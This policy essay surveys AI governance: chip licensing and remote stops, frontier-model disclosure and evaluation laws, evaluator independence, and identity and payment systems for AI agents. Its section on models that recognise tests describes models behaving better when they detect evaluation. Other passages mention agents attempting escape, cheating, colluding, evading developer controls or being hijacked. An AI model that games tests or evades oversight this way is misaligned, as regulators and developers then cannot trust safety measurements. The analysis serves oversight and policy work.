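Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are more ambitious. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out the design in 2025. A separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip monitors how the chip is used and checks that its use complies with a set of rules. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The rules could require a licence or limit the size of a training run. The guarantees are flexible because the parties to an agreement could update the rules without replacing the hardware. The same system could in principle check proofs of safety or compliance with a treaty.

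Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a simpler proposal in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Industrial AI chips would carry a trusted component that let them run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not let one country's chips run while blocking another's. Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI became dangerous. He presented the proposal as a fallback in case liability rules proved too weak.

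These proposals are far less developed than location checks. Their components are familiar. Many chips already refuse to load software without a valid signature, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by paying. But the 2024 and 2025 publications on offline licensing and flexHEGs offered only designs, and no licensing scheme was in operation across a commercial fleet of AI chips. Newsroom America reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review he intends to introduce a bill in Congress in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect.

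One objection to a remote stop is that it is itself a security vulnerability. If hospitals, banks and armies depend on AI, anyone who can switch off the chips can disrupt them all. Foreign buyers would have reason to distrust chips that the US government could disable, and some would buy Chinese ones instead.

Buterin's design requires signatures from all three bodies to run a chip, so an attacker who steals one of the three keys gains nothing. It also prevents any government from switching off only its rivals' chips. But any one of the bodies could stop every chip by refusing to sign, and a cyberattack that kept one body offline for more than a week would also stop them. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent both, but would let two bodies overrule the third in a real emergency. A stock of spare signatures would also protect against accidents, but would delay a deliberate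 stop until the stock ran out. Making the chips easier to stop in an emergency therefore also makes an unwanted stop more likely. That seems a strong reason to test licensing on a small number of chips before anything important depends on it.

### Chips and models beyond reach

The Chip Security Act would apply to chips when they are exported or transferred, so it would do little about those that smugglers have already moved. Their new owners have no reason to install tracking software and can keep the chips offline. The Act would also do little about most chips sold before any requirement starts, unless their owners accept an update.

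This gap shrinks over time relative to total AI computing capacity, which has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the chips in use today would make up about 30 percent of capacity in a year and 9 percent in two. They would still provide as much computing power as they do now for as long as they lasted.

American rules also give less control over chips that Chinese companies design and make. The July 2025 House draft would require the Secretary to assess each year how competitive foreign chips are. It would also let the Secretary, under certain conditions, waive the Act's requirements if large numbers of foreign chips undermined its goals.

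Gains in efficiency weaken hardware controls more slowly but more broadly. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that took ten thousand chips for a month would, two years later, take 1,250, few enough to fit in an ordinary commercial building. A regulator could lower its thresholds to keep up, but it would then have to collect reports from universities and mid-sized companies as well as the leading laboratories. Hardware controls are therefore best suited to the newest and most expensive models, and only for the first few years after each new ability appears.

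Controls on AI chips and data centres do almost nothing to control an open-weight model on ordinary hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The July 2025 draft covers only products marketed for AI data centres, and Buterin left consumer devices out of his plan because he did not want forced kill switches in people's laptops. Extending the controls to such devices would mean monitoring hundreds of millions of computers to find the few being misused.

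## Inspecting the companies that develop AI

The number of chips a company has limits how much training it can do, but doesn't show what the finished model is capable of or what the company's own staff do with it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) contrasts AI with cars and medical devices, which regulators can buy, take apart and test using published science. Frontier models cost too much for outsiders to reproduce, and the methods are trade secrets, so governments know mainly what the companies choose to tell them.

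Lawmakers have begun to make some of that disclosure compulsory. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under them since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

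The main federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline of the bill, so its provisions may change.

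### One model's route to release

In Europe, an American company that earns $20 billion a year and has just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations must notify the Commission, which publishes a list of models with systemic risk. California keeps no register. New York will require large developers to file a statement of who owns them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require a similar filing, renewed every year, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating a frontier model without one. The filing would list the company's names, offices, contacts and major owners, but include nothing about the model. Officials would have no ground for refusing a complete form, so the bill would create a duty to register rather than a licensing requirement.

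The company's staff then test whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, and they hold the results. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to run such tests, including adversarial ones, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have also signed a voluntary EU code of practice. They promise to send the Commission a report on each such model by the time they release it, and to use outside evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

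California and New York require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to summarise the results when they release a model, but neither state prescribes particular tests. Developers must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but mostly under voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse or offer less time than the institutes want.

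An inspector's access determines what they can find out. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm when asked certain questions. Hadfield points out that this tester can't tell how often real users ask those questions, which filters shaped the reply, or whether the company altered the model afterwards. The European Commission can demand more access, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A company that refuses risks a fine. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators access to unredacted records, staff and systems at the largest developers. Those developers could impose narrow rules to protect trade secrets, but the evaluator would have to report any material limit on its access.

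By this stage the company's engineers may have been using the model for months, and it can already do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the state has little to check it against. The FRONTIER Act would require the same reports at the federal level and let licensed evaluators examine internal use themselves. The EU's rules on internal use are weaker because most of the duties depend on the developer placing a model on the European market.

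The biggest difference from drug approval is that the company then decides whether to release the model. None of these laws or bills requires prior permission, so a government that objects has to act against a model that may already be in use. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California can sue over a missing or false report, but SB 53 doesn't let it stop a release. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

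After release, most of the evidence about a model is in the company's logs. Developers must report serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports cover only cases where something has already gone badly wrong.

### Model deployment cards

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a more regular source of information, the model deployment card. The idea came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model at release and draw mainly on pre-release tests. A deployment card would report what the model did in use, and the company could publish a new one after each financial quarter.

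Part of the card would cover customers and their agents:

- misuse by users, and incidents reported to law enforcement
- attempted, successful and refused jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards)
- how often the model cheats, oversells or misleads its users
- what people use it for

The rest would cover the developer's own use of the model:

- how much of the company's code the model writes, and how good the code is
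- attempts by agents to escape, cheat on tasks or collude with each other
- how long models run without supervision
- how many employees can access the weights

Some of the figures would be public, and only auditors or regulators would see the others. Hadfield and colleagues think the cards would be cheap to produce because companies already have most of the data. They also hope that if one company adopts the cards, the rest will feel pressure to do the same before any law requires it.

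The figures would be hard to compare, though. Suppose one developer examines 10 percent of its agents' activity and reports 20 escape attempts, while another examines everything and reports 100. If the first developer's sample was representative, its agents made about 200 attempts, twice as many as the second developer's, yet its card shows a fifth as many. Because companies that monitor less will tend to look better, each card would need to state how much activity the company examined and what it counted as an attempt, and an auditor would need to check both.

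### Who is covered, and the penalties

The table sets out the fullest duties under each law, which fall on the largest developers or most powerful models.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Fines possible since August 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 | Not passed |
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue over $500 million | As in California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
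| Disclosure | Technical file for the Commission on request; public summary of training data | Public safety framework and model reports; confidential summaries of internal risks | Much as in California, plus an ownership statement | Much as in New York, plus redacted audit and evaluation reports |
| Inspection | Commission can evaluate models and demand access | No inspection scheme | No inspection scheme | Yearly audit, and evaluators' reports at least every six months |
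| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

For the company in the example, 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of that company's turnover, so the law relies more on embarrassing companies than on fining them.

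SB 53's revenue test also exempts from most of the law's duties any laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because it covers only developers that exceed both its revenue and spending thresholds. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would close this gap. According to Quartz (2026), it covers companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

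Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't keep up with gains in training efficiency.

### Evaluators and the power to block a model

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. The auditor and developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment couldn't depend on the result. But a developer could pass this audit by following a weak framework. The largest of these developers would therefore also have to retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

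The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On an expected-value reading, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. The definition sets no upper limit on the risk. The evaluator must also estimate the benefits, which a developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

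To get a licence, a verification organisation would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are sound. Its reports would go to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit them first. The department could revoke the licence if models the organisation had approved turned out to be unsafe.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October 2026, would require much less of evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards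 for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act both let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In Anthropic's draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts such as theft or extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

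The procedures differ more than the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, blocking a model would work like this:

1. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk refers it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
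3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it if new findings support doing so.

An order could halt a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The company could challenge a final order in federal court, but it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Wilfully defying an order could lead to up to 10 years in prison.

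Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim reports that the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

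The better procedure depends largely on whether one worries more about a reckless company or a vindictive government. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch", and the FRONTIER Act would let one political appointee shut down a company's model for six weeks with almost no judicial review. But a cyberattack can do its damage in hours, long before a contested court case ends. An order that took effect immediately but lapsed unless a judge approved it within a week or so would limit both dangers.

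Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, recounts that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that overrides state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

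Both texts would override California's and New York's rules on frontier AI. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it preferred federal rules but argued that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override state laws so broadly. Overriding state law is easier to defend when federal officials can tighten the rules later. The FRONTIER Act would have them review the requirements for safety frameworks every year, whereas most changes to the rules in Anthropic's draft would need another act of Congress.

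Neither text was close to becoming law in late 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump on 29 September. By late November, committees were still fighting over which of them should lead, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026).

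### Registries, licences and regulatory markets

Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models in 2023. The developer would tell the government in confidence how much compute and data it used, where the data came from, what tests it ran and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. It wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee has the right to work. If the government suspended a registration, buyers would have to stop using the model.

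This would fill the gap in the FRONTIER Act's form, which identifies companies but not models. But the off-switch would cut off every commercial customer at once, including hospitals, while the developer's own staff could keep using the model unless another rule stopped them. Buyers would also need software that checked a model's status continuously, perhaps each time they used it. Hadfield is less worried about open-weight models, arguing that they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. That was already doubtful in 2024, when Meta reported training the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than outside estimates for GPT-4.

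A licence would go further, because the government could refuse it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee in 2023 that the government license developers of the most capable models, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws require a licence. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for an evaluation programme inside the Department of Energy. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their pay, but the government would need to employ many skilled people.

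Another approach is independent frontier auditing. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited check of particular systems to continuous verification that would still work if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The highest level might be strong enough to support a treaty between rivals. Customers and insurers could use a published level to judge how much to rely on an audit.

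Regulatory markets, which Hadfield developed with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, would turn such auditors into private regulators. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not help a terrorist group build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. It would then license competing firms to work out the tests and safeguards needed to achieve that outcome. Each developer would choose a firm and follow its rules. The government would monitor the results and revoke the licences of firms whose methods failed. Hadfield argues that officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and that if AI companies wrote the rules, they would decide how much risk the public should bear.

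The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators are close to this model. Its weak point is that developers would prefer a lenient regulator, so the market only works if the government can spot leniency. For self-driving cars, one of Hadfield's examples, crashes are common enough to compare firms. Catastrophes are too rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is p per model per year, the number of catastrophe-free model-years needed to rule out a higher risk with 95 percent confidence is

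n ≈ 3 / p

To show that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1 percent a year, a regulator would need about 300 model-years without one. With ten models in use, that would take 30 years. The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by their methods and by smaller incidents, which requires much of the expertise that regulatory markets were meant to supply.

### Models that recognise tests

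All these arrangements rely on tests, and models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Chance would be 50 percent, and the human baseline was about 92 percent. Much more capable models now exist, and there is little reason to expect them to be worse at this.

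Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

measured rate = m × (1 − r)

where m is the true rate in ordinary use and r is the share of tests it recognises. A model that misbehaves 2 percent of the time and recognises 90 percent of tests will fail only 0.2 percent of them. Running more tests makes the 0.2 percent more precise but brings it no closer to 2 percent.

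Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and cut their emissions during them. The scheme was exposed after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those road measurements is data from real use, which is probably the best argument for deployment cards. Inspectors with deeper access can also alter a model's internal workings. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

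The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for the problem. Developers would have to report a model that deceived them to evade their controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The exemption protects companies that look hard for deception, but a developer could also use it to withhold a worrying test result, at least until an evaluator found it.

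### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Government institutes are small compared with the companies they test. The UK AI Security Institute, probably the best resourced, had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as very large only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. That averages about $3.3 billion a year, well over 30 times the institute's budget. The institute's American counterpart started with about $10 million in 2024.

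With budgets like these, evaluators struggle to match the salaries that developers offer, and many of the people qualified to inspect a laboratory have worked at one or hope to. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to check their own staff for conflicts of interest. A strict ban on former employees of AI companies would probably do more harm than good, because so few other people know how these companies train and test their models. A waiting period before someone could inspect a former employer, or join a company they had inspected, would do less harm.

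When a company grants access voluntarily, an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may get the next model later, or not at all. A legal right of access removes that threat, which is a strong reason to prefer the EU's rules or the FRONTIER Act to the agreements most evaluators have worked under.

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied plants that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. In a randomised experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to other plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had a sample of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported far more accurately, and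 the plants cut their pollution.

Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund would work for AI companies too, although a judgement about catastrophic risk is harder to recheck than a pollution reading from a chimney. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a repeat assessment to check an evaluator's findings, but each developer would still choose its own evaluator.

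## Identifying AI agents and their principals

Tests and audits provide information about a model, but a shop can't use them to find out whose agent has just placed an order. Suppose Dana runs a small printing business and has an agent that keeps the office stocked. The agent buys $30 of ink from an online shop, and an hour later it tries to open a business bank account and rent 500 AI chips. Dana may have asked for all of this, a malicious web page may have hijacked the agent, or a stranger may be using Dana's name. The bank and the chip provider need to know which of these happened, though the shop hardly does.

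### Binding, certification and agent IDs

Chan and colleagues divide attribution into three parts. Identity binding establishes who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. Certification supports claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes sensitive data after a task. An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent and can include the instance's certificates and a link to its principal.

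Logins, bank checks and licence plates each do some of this work:

| | Website login | Bank's customer check | Licence plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Often leads only to a pseudonymous account, while binding leads to a legal person | Serves one bank, while other services could rely on a binding | Also leads to a person through a registry, but belongs to a single car that nobody can copy |
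| Certification | Proves control of an account, not how an agent works | Covers the customer, not the customer's software | Doesn't show whether the brakes work; a certificate is more like an inspection sticker |
| Agent ID | Can be the same for Dana and all her agents | Treats a customer with a thousand agents as one customer | Shows everyone the same number, while an agent ID can differ from one service to the next |

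Logins are a poor way to identify agents because people give their own logins to them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, describes this as a common way to give agents access. If a bank customer does this, neither the bank nor a court can tell her payments from her agent's. Companies do much the same. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a finding that only 21.9 percent of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent have them use shared API keys, which are codes that work for any program that has them.

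A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. An auditor can confirm which tools an agent can use, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will never break a safety rule. An agent also keeps its certificates if it is hijacked. Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate the "container", such as a key or a running program, but give no assurance about what the agent will do next.

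### The workshop's ID system

The August 2026 workshop run by the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, which proposed deployment cards, also designed an ID system. As Hadfield and colleagues describe it, the system would have four steps:

1. Dana registers her agent with an independent registry, which records her as its principal.
2. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), a code that stands for the agent without revealing Dana's name.
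3. Each business decides how much to check. It can ignore the PPID, confirm that one exists or ask the registry for particular facts.
4. If the agent causes harm, due process of law can open the record and reveal who Dana is. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data until then.

"Pairwise" normally means that each business gets a different code for the same agent. OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, already defines codes like this for people. One method it allows is, in simplified form,

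PPID = H(service, account, secret)

where H is a hash function, which turns its inputs into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Here the service is the shop or the bank, the account is the registry's record of Dana's agent, and only the registry knows the secret. The ink shop gets the same code every time, so it can recognise a returning customer. The bank gets a different code, so the two can't link their records by comparing codes, though they could still do so through a card number or delivery address.

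The registry would also hold an agent profile, with some standard contents:

- a "bill of materials", which lists the models the agent uses, the evaluations they or the agent have been through, and the agent's provider
- the identity of the principal
- the authorisation, meaning what the agent may do and who approved it
- other fields that depend on the setting, such as a short description of what the agent is trying to achieve

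The ink shop would probably ignore all of this, much as it would accept cash from a stranger. The bank has to know its customer, so it asks who the agent's principal is and what the principal has authorised. Suppose the profile allows Dana's agent to spend up to $100 on office supplies. It doesn't mention bank accounts, so the bank refuses and contacts Dana. The chip provider finds the same $100 limit, but 500 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $1,000 an hour.

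Hadfield and colleagues think this system could start without a new law or government body, because existing and proposed standards already cover most of its components. But because the checks are optional, a shop that ignored the PPID would have nothing to give the registry if the ink payment turned out to be fraudulent. Storing the PPID without looking anything up would take almost no effort and would be a sensible minimum.

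Pairwise codes also hide patterns of misconduct. If an agent cheats ten shops out of $30 each, every shop sees one small loss and a different code. Only the registry can link those codes to one agent, so it would have to collect complaints and look for repeat offenders.

The registry could learn a lot about honest users too. If Dana's agent contacts a clinic, a bank and a divorce lawyer, and each of them queries the registry, the registry can tell that Dana is dealing with all three. The registry could instead give the agent signed statements that businesses can check without querying it, but a business that never contacts the registry might not find out that Dana has withdrawn her permission.

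Other proposals would give registration more legal weight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's plan for tiers of registration modelled on corporate law. The lowest tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The paper's own system would also link each agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. Existing government registers are much coarser. The EU's lists AI systems and their providers, and China's lists public-facing AI services, so neither could distinguish Dana's agent from another customer's.

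### Copies, splits and mergers

A passport works because its holder can't be in two places at once, but an AI agent can copy itself. If Dana's agent makes 20 copies to compare ink prices and they all share one ID, nobody can tell which copy misbehaved, and revoking the ID stops all of them. If each copy has its own ID, the registry has to track agents that may exist for less than a second. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can handle agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years and that records their ancestry and permissions.

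*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a hash of an agent's model as a "partial identifier" because it can group agents that use the same release but can't tell them apart. The usual solution is to give each running program its own cryptographic key. SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying programs, works this way. Before issuing a credential, its software checks facts about the requesting program, such as the account it runs under and the software image it came from. If the key is stored in secure hardware, someone who copies the agent doesn't get the key.

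Each copy could then have a child ID that names its parent. Splitting an agent would work the same way, with one child ID for each branch. Merging agents is harder because they may have different principals. If Dana's agent merges with a supplier's and keeps both sets of permissions, the merged agent can spend from both accounts, which neither principal agreed to. The safest rule is probably to give the merged agent a new ID that names both parents, but no permissions until both principals grant them.

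*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a fictional case set in 2030 to show how confusing it could become to identify agents and their principals. A user lets an agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection to the contractor.

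Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out lasting agents with coherent goals. They argue that the law needs both, since principals often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do, and penalties aimed at an agent work only if they reach the right one. Child IDs, which record an agent's ancestry, would help with thin identity if everyone used them, but they wouldn't provide thick identity, because ancestry doesn't show whether 20 copies still have the same goal. Thin identity is mostly enough for a bank or chip provider, which needs a person to hold responsible for the contract.

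### Delegating and revoking permission

When an agent passes work to another agent, it should follow a rule that security engineers call scope attenuation. Each step may narrow the permissions but never widen them:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

P₀ is the set of actions Dana allows her agent to take, P₁ is the set the agent allows its helper to take, and so on. Each set can include only actions from the one before it, so an agent that may only buy office supplies can't authorise a helper to open a bank account.

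The rule doesn't limit totals, though. If Dana's agent may spend $100 and gives each of its 20 copies a limit of $100, no copy has more permission than its parent, but together they can spend $2,000. The agent would have to divide the budget among the copies, or the copies would have to share an account that stops paying after $100.

Delegation from a person directly to one agent already works fairly well. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a program use someone's account by presenting a token, a digital pass that grants limited access, instead of the password. An "on-behalf-of" token identifies both the user and the agent, so a bank could tell a customer, Dana, from her agent. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service trace permission back to the original person. If Dana's agent delegates to a price-comparison agent, which delegates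 to a third agent, a shop has no standard way to check that the third agent's authority comes from Dana.

Revoking an agent's permission takes effect only when a business next checks that permission. If a token is valid for an hour and the shop doesn't contact the issuer in the meantime, a hijacked agent making ten requests a second could make up to 36,000 more after Dana cancels. With a five-minute token, the maximum is 3,000. NIST recommends tokens that grant narrow permissions and warns against long-lived ones. It also suggests tying each token to a secret key, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. Some companies keep the credentials in a "vault" and give the agent only a reference that the owner can cancel. Cancelling a parent agent's permission should also cancel its children's, which is another reason to record ancestry.

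Dana could also approve each important step on her phone, but NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. It would make sense to ask her about the bank account and the chips, but not the ink.

### Standards in use and in draft

OAuth and SPIFFE were widely used before agents became common. The payments company Block uses them in production together with WIMSE, a newer set of standards for identifying programs across different systems. Two newer protocols are specific to agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, connects agents to tools and supports OAuth. Otsuka and colleagues criticise it because an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use all its tools without further checks. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has each agent publish a card listing its skills and how to log in to it. The card may carry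 a signature that shows who published it, but no third party checks the card's claims.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the gaps. One draft, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), combines several existing standards and links agents to their owners. In April 2026 it was a proposal from individual authors, and its security section contained only a "TODO". It has since become a working group draft. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes AIMS alongside two competing proposals for authorising agents, both named AAuth. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at the IETF's November meeting were still discussing whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. An ID system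 for agents can't work across services without agreement on this.

NIST began its own project in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked how organisations should identify agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting tokens in September and published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. The practical demonstration was still being planned in November. It also won't cover outside agents from untrusted sources (according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*), which is what Dana's agent is to the bank.

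On the consumer side, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for passwordless login, is looking at credentials that link agents to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) also names GLEIF, the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, among the organisations building ways to verify agents. According to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026), Nvidia's agent safety platform combines identity and access controls with optional monitoring in hardware.

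Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official who wants agents to have digital IDs, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Payments and cryptocurrency

Payment standards for agents are mostly designed to prove that the user wanted the purchase. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. If Dana signed a mandate for ink costing up to $40, her agent could prove to the shop that a $30 order was within its instructions. Also in September, OpenAI and Stripe released a protocol for purchases inside a chatbot, and in October Visa announced one that helps shops recognise approved agents.

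Hadfield and colleagues object that such protocols standardise payments without preventing an agent from accumulating money. An agent that made a $30 profit on each of 100,000 sales would have $3 million, even if every sale was properly authorised. They suggest compliance checks before an agent can transact, limits on the kinds of transactions it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. For instance, the bank might give Dana's agent an account that can pay known suppliers up to $500 a month but can't trade shares or send money abroad. But if the limits are too strict, agents may move to less regulated payment systems.

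Cryptocurrency is the obvious alternative to a bank. A program can create a wallet instantly without showing any ID, and nobody can reverse a payment once the network has confirmed it. If the bank turned away Dana's hijacked agent, the agent could earn cryptocurrency by working online and look for a chip provider that accepts it. Cryptocurrency also has legitimate uses for agents. Coinbase's x402 protocol, released in 2025, lets a program pay for a web service in digital dollars without opening an account.

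Hadfield and colleagues consider customer checks across the whole economy too burdensome. As a starting point, they suggest that AI companies fine-tune their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly authorises it. This could keep a well-behaved agent out of unregulated finance, but someone who wants a rogue agent can retrain an open-weight model to ignore the rule.

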